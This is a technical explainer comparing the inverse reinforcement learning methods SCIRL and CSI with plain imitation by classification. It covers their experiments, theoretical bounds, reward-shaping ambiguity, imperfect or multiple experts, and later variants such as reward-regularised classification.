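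Klein concludes that if both supervised steps are perfect and the expert visits every state with positive probability, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Klein's version for SCIRL lacked the condition on visits. Neither version rules out ties between actions. A classifier that scores every action zero and happens to break ties in the expert's favour has no classification error, but every policy is optimal for the resulting reward.

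### Choosing between CSI and SCIRL

Both steps of CSI are standard supervised learning. On mountain car, Klein combined a support vector machine and support vector regression from a common software library and left the regression at its default settings. Neural networks or boosted trees would also work, because neither the scores nor the reward has to be linear. In SCIRL both must be linear, and the user also has to estimate μ.

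CSI's classifier, however, has no information about the environment. Klein calls this step "myopic", and on the highway problem it used the same plain classifier that was a baseline for SCIRL. The bounds for SCIRL and CSI both use the symbol εc, but it refers to a different classifier in each. SCIRL's classifier may predict better from the same recordings because it has μ as input, and CSI's regression adds further errors.

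SCIRL's output is also easier to interpret than CSI's, because it is one weight per reward feature. CSI's output can be any function of state and action, and it may reflect properties of the classifier that are unrelated to the expert.

Suppose the scores are predicted probabilities, and the expert's action gets 0.99 in a state with many training examples and 0.60 in a state with few. At γ = 0.9, moving from the first state to the second has a reward of 0.99 − 0.54 = 0.45, while moving back has a reward of 0.60 − 0.89 = −0.29. The difference comes entirely from how confident the classifier is in each state, but an observer might conclude that the expert likes one move and dislikes the other.

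## How do the methods compare with each other and with copying the expert?

Experiments on SCIRL and CSI cover a highway simulator, mountain car and randomly generated decision problems. In most of them, an agent that planned with the recovered reward did better than a plain classifier trained to copy the expert. But the planning agent also had information about the environment that the classifier lacked. The classifier did better when the expert's real reward gave every state-action pair its own random value.

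### The 2012 highway test

In Klein and colleagues' simulator, a car drives on a three-lane road among slower traffic. It can move left or right, accelerate, slow down or carry on unchanged, and it can leave the road on either side. Only one other car is visible at a time, according to Klein's thesis, and at top speed the driver can't avoid it if both are in the same lane. The expert follows the best policy for a hand-written reward, which the thesis gives as 1 for top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision.

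A state consists of one of nine positions across the road for the expert's car, one of three lanes and one of nine distances for the other car, and one of three speeds. That makes 9 × 3 × 9 × 3 = 729 states, each with its own indicator feature, so the features don't indicate that collisions matter. Klein and colleagues contrast this with an earlier test on a similar simulator, where the features were so informative that random positive weights produced acceptable driving.

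For each dataset, Klein and colleagues recorded n trajectories of n steps from random starting states, with n between 3 and 20, which gives 9 to 400 transitions. SCIRL used only these recordings and the expert-only heuristic. They then computed the best policy for the recovered reward and measured its average value under the expert's real reward, with γ = 0.9 and all starting states weighted equally. They repeated each experiment 50 times. For comparison, they trained a plain large-margin classifier on the same recordings and ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method with an exact model of the simulator.

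After about 100 transitions, SCIRL performed as well as the projection method, and both were close to the expert. The plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

SCIRL was roughly 100 times faster than 70 rounds of the projection method, but its measured time may not include the planning run that turns its reward into a policy. If it doesn't, SCIRL would still be roughly 40 times faster or more with that run included, because the projection method needs a planning run in each of its 70 rounds.

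The classifier did poorly in large part because of its features. It has a separate weight for each of the 3,645 state-action pairs, so an example from one state does not affect its prediction in any other. Even 400 transitions cover at most 400 states, and the classifier's choice is arbitrary in the other 329 or more, which make up at least 45% of the starting points in the test. A classifier that could treat similar traffic situations alike would probably have done better.

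### Mountain car, and a rival that needs random data

Klein's thesis repeats the highway test and adds the mountain car task. It replaces the projection method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which avoids repeated planning by reweighting random trajectories.

The mountain-car test measures how well each method extrapolates. Every recording starts far from the exit, with the car stationary or rolling away from it. The expert continues up the opposite slope, turns around once and uses the momentum to reach the exit. The recordings therefore never include a car near the exit but moving away from it, whereas the test starts the car anywhere. Klein used recordings of 10, 30, 100 and 300 transitions, and the two shortest usually did not contain a complete run. The score is the average number of steps to the exit, capped at 300, over 100 repetitions.

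Relative entropy needs data from a second policy, so Klein supplied 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each. To turn each recovered reward into a policy, Klein used the same 5,000 transitions with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which plans from recorded transitions instead of a model. The plain classifier was a support vector machine, which Klein chose because it did slightly better than the large-margin classifier. Unlike the highway classifier, it treats nearby states alike, so it had some chance of generalising.

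SCIRL still beat it from 30 transitions onwards, and was nearly as good as the expert when the data included at least one complete run. Relative entropy was only a little better than the classifier. On the highway, where Klein gave it 100 random trajectories of ten steps, relative entropy came close to SCIRL and was far ahead of plain classification. The difference may be because five random steps hardly move the car in the valley, so the random trajectories contain little that resembles the expert's long run-up and climb.

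### CSI against SCIRL

CSI did at least as well as SCIRL on both benchmarks. The CSI paper by Klein and colleagues reports favourable results on them, and Klein tested in a thesis whether the two methods' average scores differ, using a p-value threshold of 0.01. A small p-value means that a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely if the true averages were equal.

| Problem | Expert transitions | p-value | Klein's conclusion |
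|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | CSI better |
| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 | No clear difference |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 | No clear difference |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 | No clear difference |
| Highway | 9 | 0.30 | No clear difference |
| Highway | 49 | 0.0089 | CSI better |
| Highway | 100 | 0.0018 | CSI better |
| Highway | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | CSI better |
| Highway | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | CSI better |

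The p-values show that CSI's lead on the highway is real, but not that it is large. With 100 runs of each method, the last p-value implies a gap of about three times the standard deviation between runs, but by then the runs varied so little that this gap was small. Klein calls CSI's performance slightly better, and had to enlarge the plot to values between 6.0 and 7.6 to make the gap visible. A driver who always went at top speed without accidents would score 10.

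The mountain-car result with ten transitions may come from the truncation error in SCIRL's single-trajectory estimate. This error favours the last recorded state, which is still far from the exit after ten steps. CSI doesn't add up features over time, so it avoids this problem. But the 30-transition recordings usually stopped early too, and the two methods did not differ clearly on them.

On the highway, CSI's first step is the same lookup-table classifier that failed as a copy of the expert. Adding a least-squares regression and a planner produced the best results in the comparison. Oddly, this improvement must come from the difference between the fitted reward and the reward implied by the classifier's scores, including any difference caused by the expert-only heuristic's artificial samples.

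### What the planner adds

To evaluate the recovered rewards on the highway, Klein planned with an exact model of the simulator, which the plain classifier did not have. On mountain car, the planner had 5,000 random transitions, while the classifier had at most 300 from the expert. Klein points out that planning is not part of SCIRL or CSI and is used only to judge their output. That is a fair way to judge a reward, but someone who just wants a good policy would be comparing copying from the recordings alone with planning from the recordings plus a model.

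The toy road with a smooth and a rough lane, which isn't an example from the SCIRL papers, shows how much the model can contribute. Suppose a long recording shows the expert only in the smooth lane. A plain classifier with separate weights for each state learns to stay there but learns nothing about the rough lane. SCIRL with the expert-only heuristic returns a reward of 1 for the smooth lane and 0 for the rough one, which happens to be the expert's real reward. A planner with a model of the road then finds that switching leads out of the rough lane. The planner's policy is worth 10 from the smooth lane and 9 from the rough one, an average of 9.5. If the classifier happens to choose "stay" in the rough lane, its policy is worth 10 and 0, an average of 5.

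The information about how to leave the rough lane came from the model, not the recording. A planner could have used it just as well with a much cruder reward, such as 1 in every recorded state and 0 everywhere else. Klein's experiments include a random reward as a baseline but not this cruder one, so they can't separate what SCIRL's weights contribute from what any planner would gain by heading for recorded states.

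Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, ran the highway test without giving the planner a model. They recorded five expert trajectories of up to 500 steps, set γ to 0.99 and used LSPI to turn SCIRL's reward into a policy. Their plain classifier combined 30 decision trees by boosting, which adds simple classifiers one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Unlike a lookup table, this classifier could group states together.

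When LSPI had only the expert's transitions, it failed to converge and SCIRL's policies were poor. Those transitions contained too little about other actions to plan with any reward. Piot and colleagues then added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each. With these 1,000 extra transitions, LSPI found good policies, and SCIRL did much better than the boosted classifier. SCIRL roughly matched the method Piot and colleagues introduce, which needs no planner and adds a penalty based on the implied reward to a classifier.

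This makes the highway result more convincing, because SCIRL's advantage persisted both with a better classifier and without the exact model. It also shows that, although SCIRL can find a reward from expert data alone, the reward is of little use without some record of what happens when a driver acts differently from the expert. Watson, Huang and Heess similarly argue in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* that the choice between copying the expert and inferring a reward depends on the quality of the demonstrations, how many states and actions they cover, and what other access there is to the decision process.

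### A guarantee for plain classification

In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot and colleagues ask whether estimating a reward is worthwhile at all. Their theoretical answer is no. It rests on a bound for plain classification:

E[ V^πE(s) − V^πC(s) ] ≤ 2‖R‖∞ εc/(1 − γ)²

Here πC is the classifier's policy, and the average is over the expert's stationary distribution ρE. The bound holds for any reward R, including the expert's true one, because the classifier never uses a reward. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. If πC does better than the expert, the left-hand side is negative.

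The idea of the proof is to let the expert start and hand over to the copy later. If the handover comes at once, the result is the copy's value. If it never comes, the result is the expert's. Postponing it by one step matters only if the two would choose different actions at that moment, so the whole difference is

V^πE(s) − V^πC(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( Q^πC(s_t, πE(s_t)) − V^πC(s_t) ) ]

along the expert's path from s₀ = s. Each term is what one more expert action would gain before the copy takes over.

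The expert's states always follow its own stationary distribution, so the two policies disagree with probability εc at every step. Each disagreement can change the value by at most 2‖R‖∞/(1 − γ), the difference between the best and worst possible futures. Summing over the discounted steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if εc is below 1 − γ, which is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. Piot and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, informally setting H to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and a classification error of 1%, their bound is 2 and the earlier one is 20, the largest possible loss.

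SCIRL's bound depends on classification errors in almost the same way as the bound for plain classification, but it multiplies them by the concentration coefficient Cf and adds a term for errors in the feature expectations. The proof for plain classification uses the expert's policy instead of the optimal policy for a learned reward, so its coefficient is exactly 1. Since Cf can be much larger than 1 even when the feature expectations are perfect, Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward "only adds errors".

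The bound for plain classification limits how much the copy loses under the expert's true reward, whereas SCIRL's bound applies only to the learned reward. In this respect, the theoretical case for copying is even stronger than Piot and colleagues state. But a larger upper bound does not imply a larger loss, and SCIRL's classification error may also be smaller than that of plain classification because its classifier uses the expert's feature expectations.

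The bound for plain classification also covers only starting points that resemble the training data. On the toy road, a classifier trained in the smooth lane makes no errors on the expert's stationary distribution, so its guaranteed loss there is zero. From the rough lane, it may lose everything. Piot and colleagues give a general version for training states from any distribution ν, which multiplies the bound by

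Cν = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ max_s Pr(the expert is in s after t steps) / ν(s)

where the expert starts in a state drawn from ν. If the recordings contain both lanes equally often, the expert is in the smooth lane with certainty after one step, and Cν is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 at γ = 0.9. The coefficient depends only on the expert's policy, which makes it easier to estimate than SCIRL's.

The highway and mountain-car tests used starting points from all over the state space, while the expert's recordings covered only part of it, so the failure of plain classification in these tests doesn't contradict the bound.

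### Random problems with three kinds of reward

To find out when a reward helps in practice, Piot and colleagues compared plain classification, SCIRL and relative entropy on 100 randomly generated problems. They used a standard tool, the Garnet generator, to create problems with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and a branching factor of 2 to 5. The branching factor is the number of possible next states for each state-action pair, and the generator divides the probability among them at random. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

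The expert's data was a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps from a random start. Piot and colleagues drew 100 such trajectories for each problem and each length, so every point in their plots averages 10,000 runs. Relative entropy also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps. The score is the share of the expert's value that a policy loses, with all starting states equally likely, so a policy as good as the expert scores zero. As in the highway experiment, policy iteration with a complete model turned the recovered rewards into policies, and the plain classifier had a separate score for each state-action pair.

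The only thing that changed between the three experiments was the expert's real reward.

| Expert's real reward | Result with the original dynamics |
|---|---|
| A random value for every state-action pair | Plain classification beats SCIRL as the data grow |
| Zero for all but at most 2% of the pairs | SCIRL improves; plain classification gets slightly worse, especially with little data |
| A random value for every state, whatever the action | SCIRL does best and beats plain classification, which gets worse again |

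Relative entropy followed the same pattern as SCIRL. Piot and colleagues explain this pattern by how informative the reward is about the right action. When every state-action pair has its own reward, choosing well mostly means taking the action with the highest immediate reward. A mistake loses little, because similar rewards are available in the next state. Inverse reinforcement learning also has to estimate many separate reward values, which takes a lot of data.

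When the reward is sparse, an agent that misses one of the few rewarded actions loses a lot of reward. If the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state give the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. The agent then has to follow the expert's trajectory, and a single wrong action can lose it a lot of later reward.

A short calculation supports the first part of this explanation. The random rewards had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each action has its own reward, the best of five actions averages about 1.16 and the best of ten about 1.54, so an agent that ignores the future collects more than 1 per step on average. If the reward depends only on the state, the same agent has no basis for choosing and collects about 0.

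The bound for plain classification can't distinguish these cases, because it depends on the reward only through its largest absolute value. Its proof includes the return actually lost by a mistake, Q^πC(s,πE(s)) − V^πC(s), but the bound replaces this with the largest possible loss. A bound that kept the actual loss might show why some rewards favour copying. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of their explanation.

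The expert-only heuristic, which SCIRL also used here, may have contributed too. It gives high rewards to whatever the expert encounters often. When the true reward depends only on the state, the expert heads for good states and returns to them, so the states it visits often tend to be good. But when each action has its own reward, the expert can do well in almost any state by choosing the right action, so how often it visits a state depends more on chance transitions and is weaker evidence of what it values. SCIRL with accurate feature expectations might have done better on state-only rewards, but Piot and colleagues did not test it.

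### When the dynamics change

Piot and colleagues tested whether a recovered reward works better than a copied policy when the environment changes. They made 50 altered versions of each random problem, in which every action could still lead to the same next states as before, but with different probabilities. This is a milder change than swapping the effects of two buttons.

The methods learned from recordings made in the original problem. Piot and colleagues then ran each resulting policy in the altered versions and used the expert's real reward to compare it with a new expert trained for each version. They also ran the original expert's policy unchanged in those versions, which shows how well a copy with no classification errors would perform.

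When every state-action pair had its own random reward, a perfect copy of the expert lost little. The action that was best before usually remained best, because the rewards had not changed and future rewards mattered less. Plain classification was again the better choice.

With sparse rewards, the expert's old policy lost much more, and SCIRL beat a perfect copy of it with enough data. With rewards that depended only on the state, SCIRL needed even less data to do so. Relative entropy also beat the perfect copy in both cases. Copying the expert could not have closed this gap with more recordings from the original problem or a better classifier, because the expert's old policy was no longer good enough.

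This is the strongest evidence for recovering a reward instead of copying the expert, but it depends on a planner that has a model of the altered environment. Without a model, an agent would first have to collect new data. If the expert can provide new recordings in the altered environment, an observer could copy those instead.

All these problems are also small. With at most 100 states and 10 actions, every reward and every score fits in a table of 1,000 entries, and policy iteration quickly finds an exact solution. Piot and colleagues chose such problems so that the choice of features would not influence the comparison, but in most applications choosing features is a large part of the difficulty.

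The 2014 paper by Piot and colleagues includes a harder family of random problems. These have up to 100,000 states, each with two to five coordinates, and actions lead to clusters of neighbouring states. The reward depends only on the state and is sparse, with a tenth of the states carrying one, which should suit SCIRL. But the planner, LSPI, used only the expert's transitions, and the features were bell-shaped functions centred on the recorded states. SCIRL and relative entropy both did poorly, and their results varied widely from problem to problem. Piot and colleagues attribute this to LSPI, which worked on the small problems but failed on the large ones, and to features that did not always suit the problem.

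## Is the recovered reward the one the expert was following?

An observer may want inverse reinforcement learning to find either a reward that explains the recorded behaviour or the reward the expert actually has. SCIRL and CSI are designed to find the first. In the abstract of their CSI paper, Klein and colleagues say that CSI finds a reward for which the expert is near-optimal, and many different rewards fit that description.

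Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the Lucas critique from economics to explain why the second goal matters. People's decision rules depend on the conditions they face, so a model fitted to those rules can fail when a government changes the conditions. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing people's actual rewards.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

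Potential shaping changes a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns an arbitrary number c(s) to each state s and adds c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward of every action taken in s, where s′ is the next state. In expectation, the γc(s′) subtracted at one step cancels the c(s′) added at the next, which is discounted by γ. Only c(s₀), added in the first state, remains. It is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the policies keep their ranking.

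Klein credits Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with proving that no other addition to a reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies for all transition probabilities. Klein also warns that an algorithm able to improve its objective by shaping alone would change the reward without changing its meaning.

In CSI, shaping occurs whenever the classifier adds the same amount to all the scores in a state. If q(s,a) becomes q(s,a) + c(s), the reward R_q becomes

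q(s,a) + c(s) − γE[ maxₐ′ q(s′,a′) + c(s′) ] = R_q(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

The predictions stay the same because the top-scoring action in each state still outscores the others by the same amount. In the two-state problem, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to both scores in state 1 has the following effect.

| State | Action | Next state | Score | Reward | New score | New reward |
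|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move (expert) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 10.1 |
| 1 | Stay | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Stay (expert) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Move | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −9.9 |

The expert's behaviour is still optimal, and an agent that deviates once still loses exactly 1. Leaving state 1 now seems to be worth about a hundred times as much as staying in state 2, but an agent can collect the 10.1 again only by returning to state 1, which incurs a penalty of 9.9.

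*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that shaping leaves the difference in value between any two policies unchanged, so an observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment doesn't need the exact reward. The exact reward matters for predictions under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor, and for anyone who wants to interpret the reward values.

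If the exit from state 1 is now blocked, so that "move" leaves the agent where it is, an agent with the first reward still stays in state 2. With the second reward, choosing "move" in state 1 earns 10.1 at every step. Going from state 2 to state 1 is then worth −9.9 + 0.9 × 101 = 81, compared with 1 for staying, so the agent leaves the state the expert was heading for. It also leaves when the exit is only partially blocked, if "move" fails in state 1 more than about 11% of the time.

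This happens because CSI's reward subtracts γE[c(s′)], where the average is over next states under the old dynamics. When an action starts to lead somewhere else, the subtracted term no longer cancels the bonus c in the new state, so the action gains γ times the change in expected c. Here "move" in state 1 leads to a state with c = 10 instead of c = 0, so each press gains an unwarranted 9.

The rewards that SCIRL and CSI found for this problem also differ only by shaping, which is why only SCIRL's reward still led to state 2 after the two buttons swapped effects. A reward can be useful under new dynamics without being exactly right, and SCIRL's rewards were often useful in this way in the altered random problems of Piot and colleagues.

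### How much perfect data would reveal

Cao and colleagues describe the ambiguity exactly for one kind of expert, who receives a bonus of strength τ for being unpredictable. This expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), so better actions are more likely but none is impossible. For any such policy π and any function v(s), exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

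R(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The policy determines the first term. The other two are potential shaping with c = v, and behaviour does not constrain v. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore leaves one free number for every state. In a problem the size of the highway simulator, with 729 states and five actions, a reward has 3,645 values. The policy puts 2,916 independent constraints on them, which leaves 729 unknowns.

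Recordings of an expert who always takes the best action reveal even less. They show which action is best but not by how much, so the gaps between actions can also be any size, as long as they have the right sign.

CSI still needs some v, so it uses the classifier's highest score in each state, which is a by-product of predicting actions. In the simple version this score is 1 everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the expert is equally well off in every state.

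*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions, and notes that the reward is also unconstrained at any state-action pair the expert's policy never reaches. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose preferences between earlier and later rewards can change as time passes. If such an agent anticipates these changes and randomises in the way described above, its policy still determines the reward only up to a modified form of shaping.

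Observing the expert under a second set of conditions can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two randomising experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities usually reveal it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception, which occurs when shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward. The data from both environments then fit the altered reward as well as the original.

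In the two-state problem, a short calculation shows that either swapping the buttons or changing the discount factor rules this out. An expert who presses "stay" in state 1 after the swap, and so ends up in state 2, must care about the destination rather than the button.

The two environments should also differ substantially. Cao and colleagues point out that the reward is found by solving a system of linear equations, so if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

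In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the observer chooses the environments in which the agent acts. According to Cao and colleagues, this approach can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant, even if the agent doesn't randomise. SCIRL and CSI were designed for an observer who has only existing recordings from a single environment and so can't use this approach.

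### What SCIRL's restrictions rule out

SCIRL considers only rewards of the form θᵀφ(s), which excludes most shaping. Shaping a state-only reward makes it depend on the action, unless E[c(s′)] is the same for all actions in each state. In the two-state problem, the two actions lead to different states, so c has to be constant for the shaped reward to depend only on the state. No θ can produce the 10.1 and −9.9 in the table.

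Some environments allow shaping even with state-only rewards. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment that cycles through groups of states in a fixed order. Suppose a courier alternates between a depot and a customer's address, whatever route they take. Adding 1 to the reward of every depot and subtracting 1/γ from that of every customer's address changes none of the courier's decisions, so recordings of those decisions cannot reveal how much the courier likes depots compared with customers' addresses.

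Ambiguity also remains when shaping is impossible. For example, a taxi driver who can get from any of three taxi ranks, A, B and C, to any other in one step might always go to C. If each rank has its own indicator feature, going to C is worth 0.9(θ_C − θ_A) more than going to A, and the same holds for B. The driver is optimal for every reward that makes C at least as good as the other two, so we can't tell from the driver's choices whether A is nearly as good as C or whether B is dangerous.

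With a small penalty λ, SCIRL returns about 0.74 for C and −0.37 for both A and B. A and B tie because the penalty on ‖θ‖² selects the shortest θ that gives a lead of 1. The recordings don't imply that the two are equally good. If C closed, an agent with this reward would be indifferent between A and B, but the driver might not be.

The penalty also makes the reward depend on the units used to measure the features. Suppose that every deviation from a driver's recorded behaviour would lose 1 metre per second of speed and one step in the left lane, both as discounted totals. We can't tell from the data which of these matters to the driver, and the shortest θ attributes half of the lead to each. If the observer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the same deviation loses 3.6 units of speed, and the shortest θ attributes 93% of the lead to speed.

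Klein and colleagues write that SCIRL "somehow allows disambiguating" the inverse problem, since it doesn't output trivial rewards such as zero. This modest claim is mostly fair, but when several nontrivial rewards fit the expert equally well, the penalty determines which one SCIRL returns.

Some recent methods return every reward that fits, called the feasible set. For the taxi driver, this is every reward with θ_C at least as high as θ_A and θ_B, so an observer can see that the order of A and B is undetermined. *Reward Compatibility* shows that without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

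It instead proposes a test in which the observer suggests a reward and an algorithm estimates the expert's shortfall under it. With the same linear structure, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But as the muffin example showed, rewards with the same small shortfall can lead to very different behaviour, so the observer can use the test to reject bad explanations but not to choose between good ones.

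### Experts who choose at random

SCIRL and CSI assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the expert takes one action 60% of the time and another 40%, a classifier that predicts a single action is wrong at least 40% of the time. At γ = 0.9, that error rate is far too high for SCIRL's guarantee to be informative.

The large-margin objective also loses the proportions. If the more common action leads by m, with m between 0 and 1, the average hinge loss is

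0.6(1 − m) + 0.4(1 + m) = 1 − 0.2m

This is lowest at m = 1 and rises again as m grows. An expert who took the first action every time would produce the same lead, so the reward no longer shows that the choice was close.

With three actions, the preference itself can disappear. Suppose the expert's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the most common action leads both others by m. The average loss is now

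0.4(1 − m) + 0.6(1 + m) = 1 + 0.2m

so any lead makes things worse, and a three-way tie is best. The same is true whenever no action has a majority. If every recorded state is like this and the feature expectations are exact, SCIRL returns the zero reward, although the expert has a clear favourite in each state.

Multinomial logistic regression avoids both problems because it fits the probabilities of the actions. Its scores can be linear in μ, so SCIRL can use it without any other change. If the expert's actions have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the most common action scores log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, above each of the others. With shares of 60% and 40%, the lead is about 0.41.

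### Experts who make the same mistake every time

An expert's occasional mistakes do little harm as long as they still choose the right action most of the time, but a consistent mistake looks the same as a preference. If a driver always takes a slow road because they have never heard of the new bypass, SCIRL and CSI look for a reward that makes the slow road better than the bypass. If they find one, the classification error is low and doesn't reveal the mistake.

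*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that its own approach has the same weakness. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward under the paper's model of the expert. If the expert doesn't follow that model, the recovered reward is still well defined, but it may not be the one the expert was following.

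One remedy is to assume less about the expert. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) assumes only that each demonstration is better than small variations of itself, so good steering along the slow road is not evidence that the bypass is worse.

Another remedy uses several imperfect demonstrators. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that likelihood-based methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even mistakes. Their method starts from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all of these limits.

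Suppose two taxi drivers each spend half their time at rank C, and the first spends the rest at A and the second at B. If each driver is known to lose at most half of the available reward, the reward cannot be for A alone, because the second driver would earn nothing, or for B alone, because the first would earn nothing. A reward for C alone is possible, although neither driver behaves optimally for it. Some mixtures are also possible, including a few that make A or B the best rank.

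Kim and colleagues prove that the set of surviving rewards can only shrink as demonstrators are added. They give conditions under which it approaches the set for a truly optimal expert, and one of these doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal. In experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model, the method did better than the alternatives they tested. But the observer has to know the limits. The method may discard the true reward if a stated limit is too strict, and very loose limits rule out little. Constant rewards always survive, so the method still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

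### Experts with different aims

SCIRL fits one θ to all the recordings, so if they come from people who want different things, the result is a compromise. Suppose that in the two-state problem, one person wants to be in state 1 and another in state 2, and each is already there when the recording starts. The combined data look as if they came from one person who always presses "stay".

CSI with simple scores gives staying a reward of 0.1 and moving a reward of −0.9, which penalises moving even though neither person dislikes it. SCIRL with exact feature expectations for the combined behaviour can't represent such a penalty. If both people contribute equally, their examples pull θ in opposite directions and cancel, so θ is zero. If one contributes more, that person's preference determines the reward when λ is small, and the other's examples count as classification errors.

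The simplest remedy is to run the method separately for each person, if the recordings identify them and each person has supplied enough data. In *Dealing with multiple experts and non‑stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021) instead grouped experts by what they seemed to want and estimated one reward per group. They applied this to highway drivers and Twitter users. One person's aims can also change over time, so they extended the method to detect when this happened and applied it to the operator of the dam on Lake Como.

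### Missing features

A driver avoids the right lane because it is full of potholes. If the reward features describe lanes and speeds but not potholes, SCIRL can explain the behaviour only by giving the right lane a low reward. That reward predicts the driver's choices well until the road is repaired, but afterwards it is still low for the right lane, even though the driver no longer has potholes to avoid.

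In the earlier example of speed and the left lane, each feature had a weight of 0.5 when both were in the same units. Without the speed feature, the left lane's weight doubles to 1 because it has to supply the entire lead. Training accuracy doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the missing feature. Accuracy falls only if the remaining features can't make up for the missing one.

Likmeta and colleagues regard several equally good weight vectors as a sign of badly designed features, and note that removing features can always make the solution unique. In this example, removing speed makes it unique, but the answer is wrong if the driver wanted speed. A better remedy is to record the driver in situations where speed and lane vary independently, such as a day when the left lane is the slow one. CSI allows more flexible rewards, but it can't use potholes either if nobody recorded where they were.

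### Continuous actions

Both methods choose the best action from a finite list. SCIRL needs a feature expectation for every action in each recorded state, and CSI needs the highest score in each next state. An action such as a steering angle can take infinitely many values, so neither method can compare them all.

Dividing each control's range into steps works for one or two controls. For a robot arm with seven joints and ten levels per joint, this produces ten million actions. With 400 recorded states, SCIRL would need four billion feature expectations. The simplest margin also treats all wrong actions alike, so steering one degree away from the expert's angle counts as much as steering into a wall. SCIRL's objective allows a margin that grows with the distance between two actions, which fixes this problem but doesn't reduce the number of actions.

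Levine and Koltun's method, designed for large continuous problems, approximates the reward near each demonstration and so avoids computing a full policy. Likmeta and colleagues avoid the list of actions in another way. They first fit a policy with adjustable parameters to the recordings, for example one that draws steering angles from a bell curve around a predicted value. If the expert is optimal, a tiny change to any parameter should leave the expected total reward unchanged, so they look for reward weights that meet this condition.

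Recordings of the expert are enough to estimate this condition, without planning or taking a maximum over actions. But it is weaker than optimality, because the effects are also zero for a policy that is better only than its close neighbours, and even for some policies that are worse than their neighbours.

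## How have later methods changed the recipe?

Later methods still derive a reward from a model that predicts the expert's actions, but they change the parts of SCIRL and CSI that caused problems. For example, CSI does not account for where actions lead, and SCIRL needs feature expectations for untried actions.

### Penalising the implied reward during training

CSI uses the environment's transitions only after it has trained its classifier. Reward-regularised classification (RCAL), which Piot and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses them during training. It takes the reward that CSI would extract from the current scores q and adds the size of that reward to the loss:

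J(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ maxₐ ( q(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a) ) − q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ] + (λ/M) Σⱼ | q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ maxₐ q(s′ⱼ,a) |

The sum over i is the familiar large-margin loss on N expert examples. The sum over j covers M recorded transitions, which can come from anyone. Piot and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that the expert's reward is sparse, so most actions earn no reward.

This calculation, which isn't from the RCAL paper, applies RCAL to the toy road with a smooth and a rough lane. Suppose the expert data cover only the smooth lane, while the transition data contain all four state-action pairs equally often. Plain classification leaves the scores in the rough lane arbitrary. In RCAL, an action adds nothing to the penalty if its score is 0.9 times the best score in the next state, so high scores spread backwards from the smooth lane. With a small λ, the loss is lowest when staying in the smooth lane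 scores 5.26, switching out of the rough lane scores 4.74 and the other two actions score 4.26. The classifier therefore learns to leave the rough lane without any expert examples from it and without a planner. The implied reward is 0.53 for staying in the smooth lane and zero for everything else.

The result depends on the mix of transitions in the data. If staying in the smooth lane is more than 1.9 times as common as each of the other pairs, the optimal solution assigns a reward of −1 to switching out of the smooth lane and zero to everything else. The two actions in the rough lane then tie, so the classifier does not favor leaving it.

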